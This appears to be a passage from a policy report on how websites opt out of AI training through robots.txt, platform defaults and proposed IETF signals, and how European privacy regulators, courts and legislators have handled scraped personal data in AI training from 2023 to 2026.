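These percentages describe the sources that AI developers most want, and ordinary sites restrict crawlers far less often. Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5 per cent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample. Lawenda cites a later study which found that 10.6 per cent of the million most visited sites blocked GPTBot completely. Another study she cites found that 60 per cent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1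 per cent of misinformation sites, so a developer that obeys these files loses a larger share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites.

Lawenda's own count, from October 2026, is much broader, covering 3,445,751 working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Of these, 45,837, or 1.3 per cent, had opted out. Sites on a list of the world's most popular were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out as the rest. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3 per cent had opted out. This may be because bigger sites have staff to maintain the file, because their material is more valuable, or because some small owners want AI products to find them. The data cannot separate these explanations.

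Lawenda estimated that at most 0.092 per cent of sites in any of the five countries had an opt-out in their terms of service. This figure is not directly comparable with the 45 per cent from Longpre and colleagues, who looked at major text sources and counted restrictions on crawling in general. Lawenda looked at ordinary sites and counted only terms about mining or AI training.

### Refusals that a platform writes

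Most site owners never write a robots.txt file. The company that hosts their shop or blog generates one and may decide what it contains. Lawenda compared each file with the templates of known platforms and hosting companies, and also looked for identical files on several sites. Lawenda could then distinguish refusals that the platform sets by default from those that the owner has to switch on.

| Platform | How the refusal gets into the file | Share of its sites that refuse |
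|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, online shops in Poland | Already on | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, online shops in the Czech Republic | Already on | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | The customer switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | The owner switches it on | 0.19% |

The Shoptet line allows search but not training. It appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet added it to all of them at once. Lawenda opened a trial shop in November and found those choices already selected. Shoptet's template accounts for 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs on the list. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent, close to Germany's 0.70. In a statistical model, platforms accounted for 90 per cent of the difference between the two countries. This is only an association, because Lawenda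 identified the platform from the same file that contained the refusal.

Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". A similar problem arose in 2012, when Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default and advertisers refused to honour it because it did not express the user's own choice. An AI developer could raise the same objection to the refusals from 60 per cent of Czech Shoptet shops. Many shopkeepers probably don't know about the setting, and they often don't own the rights in the manufacturers' photographs that they display. It is still unsettled whether such a refusal counts in European law.

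The developer's argument also applies to permission. Under the European exception, an owner who does nothing has permitted mining, but that owner has made no more of a choice than the shopkeeper. It is hard to see why silence should count as real permission if a preselected refusal does not count as a real refusal. Asking owners would be fairer. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers.

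### What Common Crawl's list leaves out

Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, as many researchers do. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse it rarely get onto the lists. Counts of refusals based on those lists therefore leave out some of the sites most likely to refuse.

Slovakia publishes every registered domain, so Lawenda could measure the error. Of 10,000 domains drawn at random, 7,787 worked. The opt-out rate was 2.94 per cent among the 2,010 sites on Common Crawl's list and 4.78 per cent among the 5,777 that were not. The rate for the whole sample was 4.30 per cent, so using only the listed sites understates the Slovak rate by about a third. Almost all of the difference came from sites that block CCBot. The other countries' registries do not publish their domains, so the size of the error there is unknown.

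The list also exaggerates the importance of platforms. Platform defaults account for 71 per cent of Slovak opt-outs on the list but only 30 per cent in the random sample, where files that appear on a single site account for 47 per cent. After this correction, platform defaults still reach far more sites than optional settings do, but the finding that they produce most of a country's opt-outs no longer holds, at least for Slovakia. The Czech figure of 78 per cent may be too high for the same reason. However, software generated some of the single-site files, and the study could not detect blocking that happens inside a network and leaves no trace in any file.

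### Whether crawlers obey

One of the two main ways researchers have tested compliance is to study server logs, which record each request and the name the visitor gives. Kim and colleagues (2025) used their own university's logs in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. Over 40 days, they changed the robots.txt files from lenient to strict and tracked how 130 self-identified crawlers responded. The crawlers were less likely to comply as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all.

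In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu and colleagues built test sites, told AI crawlers to keep out, and recorded which ones fetched pages anyway. Most of the crawlers that large companies use to collect training data obeyed. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not, and neither did most of the assistants that fetch a page when a user asks about it. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 professional artists and found that many had never heard of robots.txt or could not edit it on the platforms they used.

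Both methods depend on crawlers identifying themselves accurately, so they probably overestimate compliance. A crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser looks like a human reader in the logs.

Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of doing that in August 2025. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had listed, closed them to all crawlers, and asked Perplexity's product about them. Perplexity gave detailed answers about the pages. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, another crawler visited, identifying itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and using addresses Perplexity did not list as its own. Cloudflare estimated this traffic at three to six million requests a day. In the same test, ChatGPT read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling.

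Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it, and that it used that company's automated browser for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user who has just asked about it is acting for a reader and should not count as a crawler. Both companies had a commercial interest in their own accounts, since Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers and Perplexity sells answers made from web pages. The argument about readers is serious, because browsers are not expected to consult robots.txt, but it is weaker from the publisher's side, because the publisher loses the visit whether the assistant counts as a reader or a crawler.

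*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites figures from the firm ScalePost showing that the four largest AI developers' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler needs the file only once a day, so the low percentage is no evidence that these crawlers ignore it. Because the figures are combined totals, they could still include a crawler that never reads the file.

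### Two drafts with a group behind them and one without

The IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences in early 2025 to give sites a common language for these choices. Its work is in two documents, one on the vocabulary and one on where to put it.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three uses. Training means changing the weights of a generative model. "AI use" means giving the material to such a model as input, unless the user supplied it directly. Search means directing people to a page, with a link and perhaps an excerpt but no generated summary. A site may allow or disallow each use, or leave its preference unknown, and where two statements conflict the stricter one applies. Permission for search also covers training models that serve only the search engine, even if the site has refused training.

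The editors have not yet decided whether a user who gives a chatbot a web address has supplied the page "directly". Perplexity and Cloudflare disagreed about much the same question.

Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, proposed a new line for robots.txt, such as "Content-Usage: train-ai=n". The existing Allow and Disallow lines would still control what a crawler may fetch, and the new line would control what its operator may do with the pages. The server could also send the same statement with each page. A changed preference would apply only after a crawler had read the new file and fetched the page again. This version expired in May 2026, and Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage* listed it as lapsed in August. Cloudflare's similar format, Content Signals, which Shoptet uses, also went to the IETF as a draft, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), which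 expired in April 2026.

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a third document, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. He avoided new kinds of line, because crawlers already in use tend to discard lines they don't recognise. His proposal puts a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
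```

This tells every participating company that the site refuses training, except on its press kit, where it states a preference in favour. A crawler may still fetch a page marked "Disallow" for search, as long as its operator does not train on it, so "Disallow" here no longer means that the crawler should stay away. The photographer would need only two lines, whatever new crawlers appear, provided their owners take part.

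Under the draft, a site that tells every crawler to stay out through an asterisk group in robots.txt has not refused training, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*. This makes no difference while crawlers obey the asterisk, but it could matter for copies that a developer gets elsewhere. Few sites would be affected, since adding those that tell all crawlers to stay out raised Lawenda's highest national rate only from 3.82 to 4.03 per cent.

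Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, which receives more than a thousand such individual drafts each year. The working group has adopted the first two documents but has not yet considered Kelley's. Alissa Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks the group's decision may not matter, because the new lines will become the standard in practice if the largest companies read them and site owners write them.

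### What the companies promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted his draft. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, pointed out that none of them was yet honouring the opt-out.

| Company | Commitment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Obey the shared signal, and offer separate settings for training and for grounding | 1 February 2027 |
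| Google | Treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the file has its own rule for Google-Extended | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Obey the signal alongside its existing crawler rules | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Support the draft | Work has started, no date given |
| Meta | None | None |

OpenAI made its commitment in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, where it called the effort voluntary. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes at length from the post containing Google's commitment. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, found the more precise date of "early 2027" in Google's documentation and found Kelley's statement for Anthropic on a mailing list. According to Abu-Fadel, a Meta spokesman said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences,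 but Meta has not agreed to read this signal.

The same two lines will have different effects at different companies. At Google they will also keep a site out of grounded answers in the Gemini app, because Google-Extended covers both training and grounding. At Microsoft the owner can refuse training and still let the Copilot assistant cite her pages.

Microsoft is also retiring its older method of limiting AI use. In 2023 it told site owners, in *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*, that they could limit AI use by adding a "NOCACHE" or "NOARCHIVE" tag, and that it might train on pages without either. Owners who rely on those tags must choose new settings by 1 March 2027 to keep their restrictions (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). Temporary settings for grounding become available on 15 December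 2026 and expire on 30 September 2027. An owner who used the tags in 2023 and doesn't follow news about Bing may be treated as willing in 2027 even though she still objects.

### What the shared signal leaves open

Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition that works on standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted until someone refuses. Strictly, a site without the new lines has expressed no preference, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should assume in that case. But a developer that wants the data will normally assume permission, and by Lawenda's figures nearly 99 per cent of sites have expressed no preference. Springer also complained that the companies had backed the draft together before the IETF reviewed it.

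The signal covers only training, although publishers now worry at least as much about chatbots that fetch an article and answer from it. Alissa Cooper notes that Google and Microsoft together run almost the whole search market. They could have supported an equally simple way to permit search and refuse training, using the definition of search that the working group had mostly agreed on. The working group is still arguing over live retrieval.

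Under pressure from regulators, Google began testing a separate control for its AI search features in June 2026. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes it as a setting in Google's own tool for site owners, with every site included unless its owner changes it. British rules require Google to let publishers leave these features, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*. A regulator can therefore enforce this opt-out, whereas the shared signal is voluntary except where European law and the Code of Practice oblige developers to respect opt-outs.

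Paul Bannister, of the advertising company Raptive, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies had not promised to avoid material from third-party scrapers or from Common Crawl. This is the most important gap. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, looks for its own name or an asterisk in robots.txt. If the photographer adds only the two new lines, CCBot can still copy her pages into a public archive that anyone can download. It can also copy the Shoptet shops' pages, because their line refuses training but does not stop CCBot from fetching. A developer can then train on the archive without sending a crawler to any of these sites. OpenAI has named Common Crawl as its only large public dataset.

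She could block CCBot too, but that would also remove her from an archive that scholars use. It would make more sense for developers to check the archive for refusals before training on it. Common Crawl keeps copies of robots.txt files, which Lawenda used to date the change at Shoptet, and a program could compare each archived page with its site's latest refusal. This would cost far less than training a model, so a developer could hardly call it infeasible.

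The new signal makes it easier for a site owner to refuse but harder to check whether a company has complied, because she loses her best evidence, the server log. If she tells GPTBot to stay away and it comes anyway, the log records the visit. If she allows a search crawler to fetch her pages but asks its operator not to train on them, the log looks the same whether or not the operator complies. Only someone with access to the training data can tell.

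### Blocking crawlers and charging them

Blocking, unlike robots.txt, doesn't rely on crawlers to comply. Cloudflare's customers route their traffic through its network, so it can recognise many crawlers by their addresses and behaviour and return an error instead of the page. Liu and colleagues tested such blocking and found that it protects better than robots.txt, though some crawlers still get through. It also sometimes blocks human readers by mistake, and it lets one company decide who counts as a crawler.

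A barrier also cannot separate uses that share a crawler, as Google's search and AI answers do. For such a company, only a signal can distinguish between uses, and it works only if the company obeys it.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", which lets a site's owner allow, block or charge individual crawlers. A crawler that has to pay receives a price with the response "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved decades ago but hardly anyone had used. The crawler can then repeat the request and state that it accepts the price, and Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. Crawlers prove who they are with a cryptographic signature, so others cannot impersonate a well-behaved crawler.

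This is close to asking permission for each item, which developers say they cannot do at scale. One program requests a page, another replies with a price, and the exchange takes a fraction of a second. Asking was difficult partly because people had to write to each other, which is unnecessary when both sides are programs.

The photographer may earn little. If she charged a tenth of a cent a page, and a crawler fetched all 2,000 of her pages every month, she would earn $24 a year. A large news site with exclusive reporting could charge much more, or use the barrier to get a developer to negotiate a proper licence. The payment also buys only a copy of the page, and she would not learn from the payment what the developer did with it. Nor does it cover copies of her pictures on other people's sites, where someone else decides whether to charge.

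## Data protection authorities confront scraped training data, 2023 to 2026

Crawler signals such as robots.txt let website operators refuse scraping, but they don't help someone who appears in a local news report, a sports club's results or a stranger's photograph. The GDPR still covers that person's data, whoever publishes it. In 2023 European regulators began to work out what AI developers owe to such people, who have usually had no dealings with the developers.

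### Italy orders a publicity campaign

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation that soon extended to OpenAI's training data. OpenAI had trained its models mostly on public web pages, and its privacy policy did not mention the people whose data those pages contained. On 30 March the Garante temporarily barred the company from using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

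Twelve days later the Garante offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions, most of which it summarised in a public statement, *ChatGPT* (2023). Several of the conditions protected people who had never used the chatbot. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training for non-users as well as users. It also had to give non-users online tools to object to the use of their data and to correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them. If a correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data.

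An objection form on a web page helps only people who know to look for it. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) therefore also required OpenAI to run a campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online by 15 May. The campaign had to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data, and where to find the notice and the form.

OpenAI published the notice and the forms by the end of April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported. OpenAI counted a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, advertising space in two daily papers on 15 May and a page on its own website as its public information campaign. It also proposed a video for the Garante to release through the regulator's own channels. The Garante had approved none of this in advance and objected strongly. OpenAI then offered television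 and radio messages, but the regulator doubted that they would reach the intended audience.

### The fine and the Rome court

In November 2024 Italy's Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, about 1.6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for 2023, and ordered a new six-month campaign. More than a third of the fine, 5.68 million euros, was for the failed campaign. The decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), also covers missing notices, the lack of age checks and a failure to report the March 2023 fault to the Garante.

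OpenAI argued that it had kept the public informed since 2016 through more than 170 posts, research papers and articles. The Garante replied that OpenAI had not explained why ordinary people would read them, especially people who did not use its products. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but the training data might concern anyone in the country with information about them online.

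The Garante also found that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal ground for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The first draft of OpenAI's assessment was dated 24 February 2023. The Garante left it to the Irish regulator to decide whether legitimate interest, the ground OpenAI eventually chose, was valid.

Ireland was involved because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company operating across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main office. Ireland recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had formally charged the company. The Garante maintained that it could still punish breaches OpenAI had completed before that date.

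The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the original regulator has already made a final decision. The Garante thought this applied only to continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the question arose "mainly" for those. The court read "mainly" as describing the usual case without excluding others. It added that the Garante's reading would force a judge to examine a breach in detail just to determine which regulator could act.

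The court did not consider whether OpenAI should have told people about the training. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the ruling procedural in form but, in practice, a defeat for the regulator on the merits. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the annulled order had been Europe's only final decision on the period when ChatGPT launched.

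*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the reasoning unpersuasive and sees a gap in enforcement, because a company can launch a product from abroad, open a European office after regulators start asking questions, and have the national cases against it moved to a new lead regulator. The rule prevents several regulators from punishing the same conduct, and other countries had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. But it leaves the people concerned dependent on whether and when the Irish regulator acts. The campaign the Garante wanted for Italians never ran, because OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the second order and the judgment then cancelled it.

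### Legitimate interest replaces consent

In 2023 the Garante told OpenAI to choose either consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on its users' data. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which has become the usual basis for AI training in Europe. It lets a developer train on people's data without asking them first, but only if the developer can show that the training passes a three-part test.

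The first part of the test requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify, and few developers fail this part.

Next, the use of personal data must be necessary. A regulator asks whether it serves the developer's purpose, and whether an equally effective method would intrude less. A developer that needs examples of everyday Italian may not need pages listing people's home addresses. Developers can argue that relying on consent is not equally effective, because a dataset limited to people who agreed is nearly always smaller.

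Most of the protection therefore depends on the third part, which weighs the developer's interest against the rights and interests of the people concerned. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, how its use might affect people and whether they could reasonably expect that use. If their interests outweigh the developer's, the developer can add safeguards until the balance changes. Measures the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

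The developer makes this assessment itself, normally without involving the people it concerns. A regulator may later reject it, but often only after training has taken place.

The EDPB set up a task force in April 2023 to co-ordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT. Its report of May 2024 contained only "preliminary views", as the Cross-Border Data Forum points out. The task force accepted that safeguards such as filters might shift the legal balancing test in favour of scraping, but said that technical impossibility did not excuse breaking the law. It also said that because users tend to believe ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI had to explain how unreliable those answers could be, and that this warning did not release the company from its duty of accuracy.

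The EDPB went further in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted on 17 December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It confirmed that developers could rely on legitimate interest if they passed the test for it. A developer could strengthen its case by letting people object without giving reasons, or by giving them time to object between collecting the data and using it.

The EDPB also rejected the idea that a model is automatically anonymous because it consists of numbers. A developer that wants to treat its model as anonymous must show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, through ordinary queries or deliberate attack, is insignificant. If the training was unlawful, a regulator may order the developer to delete the dataset or even the model. Businesses that use someone else's model must also look into its origins, and Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for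 AI Web Scraping* (2026) warns that regulators may act if they do not.

The opinion did not approve or reject any particular model. It left those decisions to national regulators.

### Meta asks its users to object

Unlike OpenAI, which did not know most of the people in its training data, Meta had an account for nearly everyone whose posts it wanted. In 2024 it told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train AI on their public posts, relying on legitimate interest. Users could object by filling in a form. The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and in June Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. The dispute led the regulator to ask for Opinion 28/2024.

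Meta tried again in April 2025. It sent notices in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form, and said it would use adults' public posts and comments but not their private messages. Training was to start on 27 May, so anyone who wanted to keep all their old posts out of it had about six weeks to object.

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, in an urgent procedure that allowed only a provisional assessment. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It acknowledged that the dataset would be huge and would include data about children and people who had never joined Meta's platforms, but still found in Meta's favour, partly because search engines could already find the posts and Meta would strip out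 details such as names and email addresses. Users had also received notice, and could object or make their posts private.

Meta did not announce how many people objected. When Bisnode informed people by email, about 1.8 per cent objected. At that rate, Meta would receive 1.8 million objections for every 100 million users. A low figure would be hard to interpret, because most people might not have minded or might have deleted the email unread.

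Meta gave people it could easily reach only a chance to object, rather than asking for their consent. Meta's defenders can point out that the GDPR does not rank consent above the other legal grounds. Public posts also mention friends, relatives and strangers, so the poster's consent would not cover everyone in them. A dataset drawn only from people who opted in might represent some languages and age groups poorly, so that the resulting model would serve them worse.

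Critics say Meta didn't ask for consent because it expected most people to ignore the question or refuse. Asking was feasible, since Meta was already sending each user a message and could have added yes and no buttons. Since late 2023 it had also asked Europeans to choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription.

Both explanations are probably right. The legal one shows why Meta was allowed to proceed without consent, and the commercial one shows why it wanted to. The large number of users does not explain the choice, because software could have counted their answers as easily as it sent the notices. By asking for an "equally effective" alternative, the Cologne court accepted the argument that compliance would defeat the project.

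People without accounts were in a weaker position than users. If a woman has no account and her cousin posts a photograph of her on a public profile, Meta does not notify her, so she has to learn about the AI training some other way before she can object.

### Draft rules for scrapers

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are the regulators' most detailed attempt so far to apply the GDPR to scraped training data. They are still a draft, version 1.0 of 7 July 2026. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, and IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026) predicts some clarifications but no major change in the final version. The draft covers private organisations that scrape outside websites or reuse datasets scraped by others. It does not cover a company's use of its own users' data, such as Meta's use of its users'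 posts.

The EDPB considers consent an unlikely ground for scraping, because a developer usually has no contact with the people concerned and cannot identify them all. It also does not infer consent to AI training from a public post or the absence of a robots.txt file. A developer therefore has to justify its use of personal data from every site, including those that did not opt out. Copyright law, by contrast, lets a developer copy a page for mining if the site has not opted out.

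A website's refusal carries weight in the balancing test. Users cannot reasonably expect a scraper to take their posts for AI training if the platform blocks scrapers and tells them it does not allow such training, but they can if it has no such ban and warns them that others may scrape their posts. A person's legal protection therefore depends partly on settings the platform chooses. The EDPB also tells developers to exclude sites that clearly refuse scraping, which makes robots.txt part of privacy compliance.

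The draft gives an example of a developer that should normally pass the balancing test. The developer uses only free public sources and content that people have "manifestly made" public themselves, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. Few large crawls would fit this description, because much of what the web contains about a person was written by someone else. In a contrasting example, a company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no extra precautions cannot rely on legitimate interest.

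### Who still gets a message

A developer that scrapes personal data must inform each person unless the GDPR's exemption for impossible or disproportionate effort applies. Deciding whether the effort is disproportionate means weighing it against the effect on people. The European Data Protection Board accepts that the exemption may often apply, but warns developers not to rely on it "routinely" unless they work on archives, research or statistics.

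| | Old posts from social media and forums | Closed discussion group |
|---|---|---|
| People concerned | Thousands or millions | 5,000 |
| Age of the data | Up to 20 years | Up to two years |
| What identifies them | Nothing directly | Full names, email addresses, participant numbers |
| What the developer owes | A public notice and other safeguards | A message to each person |

These cases differ in every respect, so they do not settle the cases in between. Suppose a developer scrapes recent pages about three million people, and 300,000 of them have an email address on the page. Emailing them would cost very little. But the EDPB wants developers to weigh the dataset as a whole, so a developer might argue that it need not notify anyone individually. The Polish regulator instead insisted that Bisnode notify everyone whose contact details it held. That approach seems better, because the lack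 of addresses for 2.7 million people does not make it harder to email the other 300,000.

In the example of the old posts, the developer also excludes pages that identify people directly. It then no longer has the data of many people it could have written to, which is better for most of them than receiving a message. The GDPR also does not require a developer to identify people merely to inform them.

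### A list of sources and an early refusal

The EDPB says the public notice that replaces individual messages should describe the data, the purpose and the legal ground, and precisely identify the sources. If a complete list of sources is impossible or disproportionate, the developer should list as many as it can, describe what kinds are missing and explain why. The EDPB calls it good practice to publish the domain names and page addresses in searchable form, with the dates of collection.

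A photographer could learn much more from such a list than from the AI Act's training summaries, which leave out most small sites. She could look up her own website and the club page that mentions her. But the searchable format is only a recommendation, and the notice would not show which items about her the developer kept after filtering.

The EDPB also encourages developers to let people object before their data is collected. A developer could keep an opt-out list where people identify their accounts on particular sites, so that its crawler can skip them. The draft calls this a "discretionary and prior" right to object. It apparently requires no special reasons, whereas the GDPR's ordinary right to object to processing based on legitimate interest requires grounds relating to the person's own situation.

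Only an early objection can keep a person's data out of a model altogether, but the draft makes it one of several optional safeguards. Objecting could also take more than eight hours if 50 developers kept separate lists and each form took ten minutes, and the person would have to object again whenever another developer started crawling. A shared list would solve this, but it would have to hold identifying details of people who want more privacy.

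Responsibility is also divided between the organisation that scraped a dataset and the developer that later trains on it. In principle, each answers for its own use of the data, but if they planned the project together, they are jointly responsible. The EDPB recommends that the developer link to the original scraper and explain how the scraper collected the data. This is clearer than telling someone to contact the hosting website, as happened to the person who found her medical records in an image dataset, but she may still have to complain to two organisations.

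### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

The GDPR prohibits using data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. A large crawl will almost certainly collect some of this data, and a developer cannot always recognise it beforehand. Under a strict reading, most large-scale scraping might therefore be illegal.

The EDPB takes a possible solution from *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about Google. Four people had asked Google to remove search results that revealed, for example, a criminal conviction and a former job with the Church of Scientology. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applied to search engines too, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the search engine had to check a link when the person concerned complained about it, but did not have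 to check the whole web in advance.

The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can apply to training data under four conditions. The developer's activity must resemble a search engine's in relevant ways. The sensitive data must be incidental and residual, meaning that some gets through even though the developer tries to keep it out. This data must be difficult or impossible to detect in advance. The developer must take the measures within its power to prevent the data from spreading.

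Those measures apply throughout the model's life. Before collection, the developer filters out sites likely to contain sensitive data. After collection, it deletes any sensitive data it discovers, along with any data that someone's request plausibly indicates is sensitive. During development, it tests whether attackers can extract sensitive data from the model. Once the model is in use, the developer monitors the output and blocks any sensitive data that appears.

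The comparison with a search engine is imperfect. When Google removes a link from the results for someone's name, it ends the harm its search engine caused. A developer can delete a sentence about that person from its dataset, but a model already trained on it may still contain the information. The EDPB recognises that the cases may differ and says the ruling gives no general exemption. The Cologne court had been less hesitant in the Meta case, where it relied on the same ruling to hold that the prohibition would apply to third parties' sensitive data only after they asked for its removal. The EU may settle the matter by legislation. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026), the Digital Omnibus proposals would create an explicit legal basis for residual sensitive data.

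### Filters or letters

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the EDPB for admitting that developers may not know what data they have collected and cannot easily make a model forget it. But it objects that the EDPB does not always adjust its requirements accordingly. For example, the EDPB writes that it is "not obvious" how a developer can account for data it cannot identify, and then insists that the developer do so.

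A related criticism is that hardly anyone will read the public notice. The Garante made this point about OpenAI's research papers, and it applies almost as well to a notice on a company website that most of the people concerned have never visited. Journalists, researchers and regulators can compare the notice with what the developer does, but the people in the data cannot object if they never see it. Safeguards such as filters do not fill this gap, because a person whose data gets past them still does not know that she has anything to complain about.

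Safeguards may protect many more people than notifying each person by letter would. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* (2026) notes that developers that filter data, publish their sources and offer opt-outs are much more likely to pass the balancing test, which gives them a reason to take these measures. Suppose a crawl collects the phone numbers of a million people. A filter that recognises 95 per cent of the numbers would protect 950,000 people without their having to do anything. If the developer instead wrote to all million, and people objected at Bisnode's rate, about 18,000 would get their numbers removed.

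This argument is strong for information with a recognisable format, such as phone and social security numbers. It is much weaker for a forum post that describes a neighbour's breakdown without medical terms, because software may miss the post and the neighbour would very much want to know about it. The argument also depends on how well the filter works, which outsiders usually cannot test.

A developer can also filter first and then write to the remaining people whose addresses it has, which would cost little once the filter has reduced their number. The EDPB's example of the 5,000 group members takes this approach for small datasets, and cost alone would not stop developers from using it for larger ones.

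### Objecting to a finished model

An objection that arrives after training has less effect, since a developer cannot easily delete personal data from a model, as the EDPB acknowledges.

In November 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected false statements about people where it could, for instance by further training the model. Where that failed, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. It said it had also trained its models to refuse requests for private information, except about public figures. The Garante's April 2023 order had allowed erasure when correction was impossible, but in practice blocking the output became the substitute for both correction and erasure.

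The EDPB's draft takes a similar approach to sensitive data. It says that if such data appears in a model's answers despite earlier precautions, the developer should immediately strengthen its output filters or restrict the prompts that produce it. In the longer term, the developer should consider unlearning, which means changing the model so that it no longer holds the information. The EDPB says unlearning could replace filters and retraining if it one day guarantees deletion. The draft sets no deadline for moving from the immediate measures to unlearning.

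A filter can still help someone whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal. She wants above all to stop it from repeating this to employers and neighbours, and a filter can do that within days. She can also test the filter by asking about her own name, which is easier than checking a promise about training data. But blocking a common name affects everyone who shares it, and blocking a particular claim may miss the same claim in other words.

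Filters also work only where the developer controls the service. If the developer has released the model for download, anyone who runs a copy can leave the filter out. The developer cannot recall those copies, just as LAION could not recall its dataset.

Developers could give late objections more effect without retraining on demand. Because they replace their models often, they could remove a person's data from the dataset at once and train the next model without it. They would have to keep enough information about her to recognise her data if a later crawl collected it again. She would wait months instead of days for a model that had not learned from her data, and the developer would rely on a filter for the old model until withdrawing it.

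## Two ways to rewrite the privacy duty, 2025 to 2026

Data protection authorities can interpret the GDPR, but only legislators can change the duties in it. Since 2025 the EU has been preparing a rule that would confirm AI developers' freedom to use personal data without asking. California has instead built a website where a resident can tell several hundred companies at once to delete her data.

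### The Commission's article and the Council's

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to amend several EU digital laws. The part on AI, which postponed some duties under the AI Act, has been in force since July 2026. The part on data, which would amend the GDPR, is not yet law.

The Commission wanted to add an Article 88c to the GDPR. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the article would let companies rely on legitimate interest, the ground in Article 6(1)(f), for the "development and operation of an AI system", unless another law explicitly requires consent. Developers would have to give people an "unconditional right to object". Under the ordinary right to object, people must give personal reasons, and the company can refuse if its own reasons are compelling.

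National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, explicitly opposed the new article in their compromise text of 15 April 2026 (Agence Europe, 2026), although the EU's data protection bodies had supported the idea in February, provided it came with safeguards. The article reappeared in September, renumbered 88bis, in a leaked draft from the Council's new Irish presidency. On 21 October the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position.

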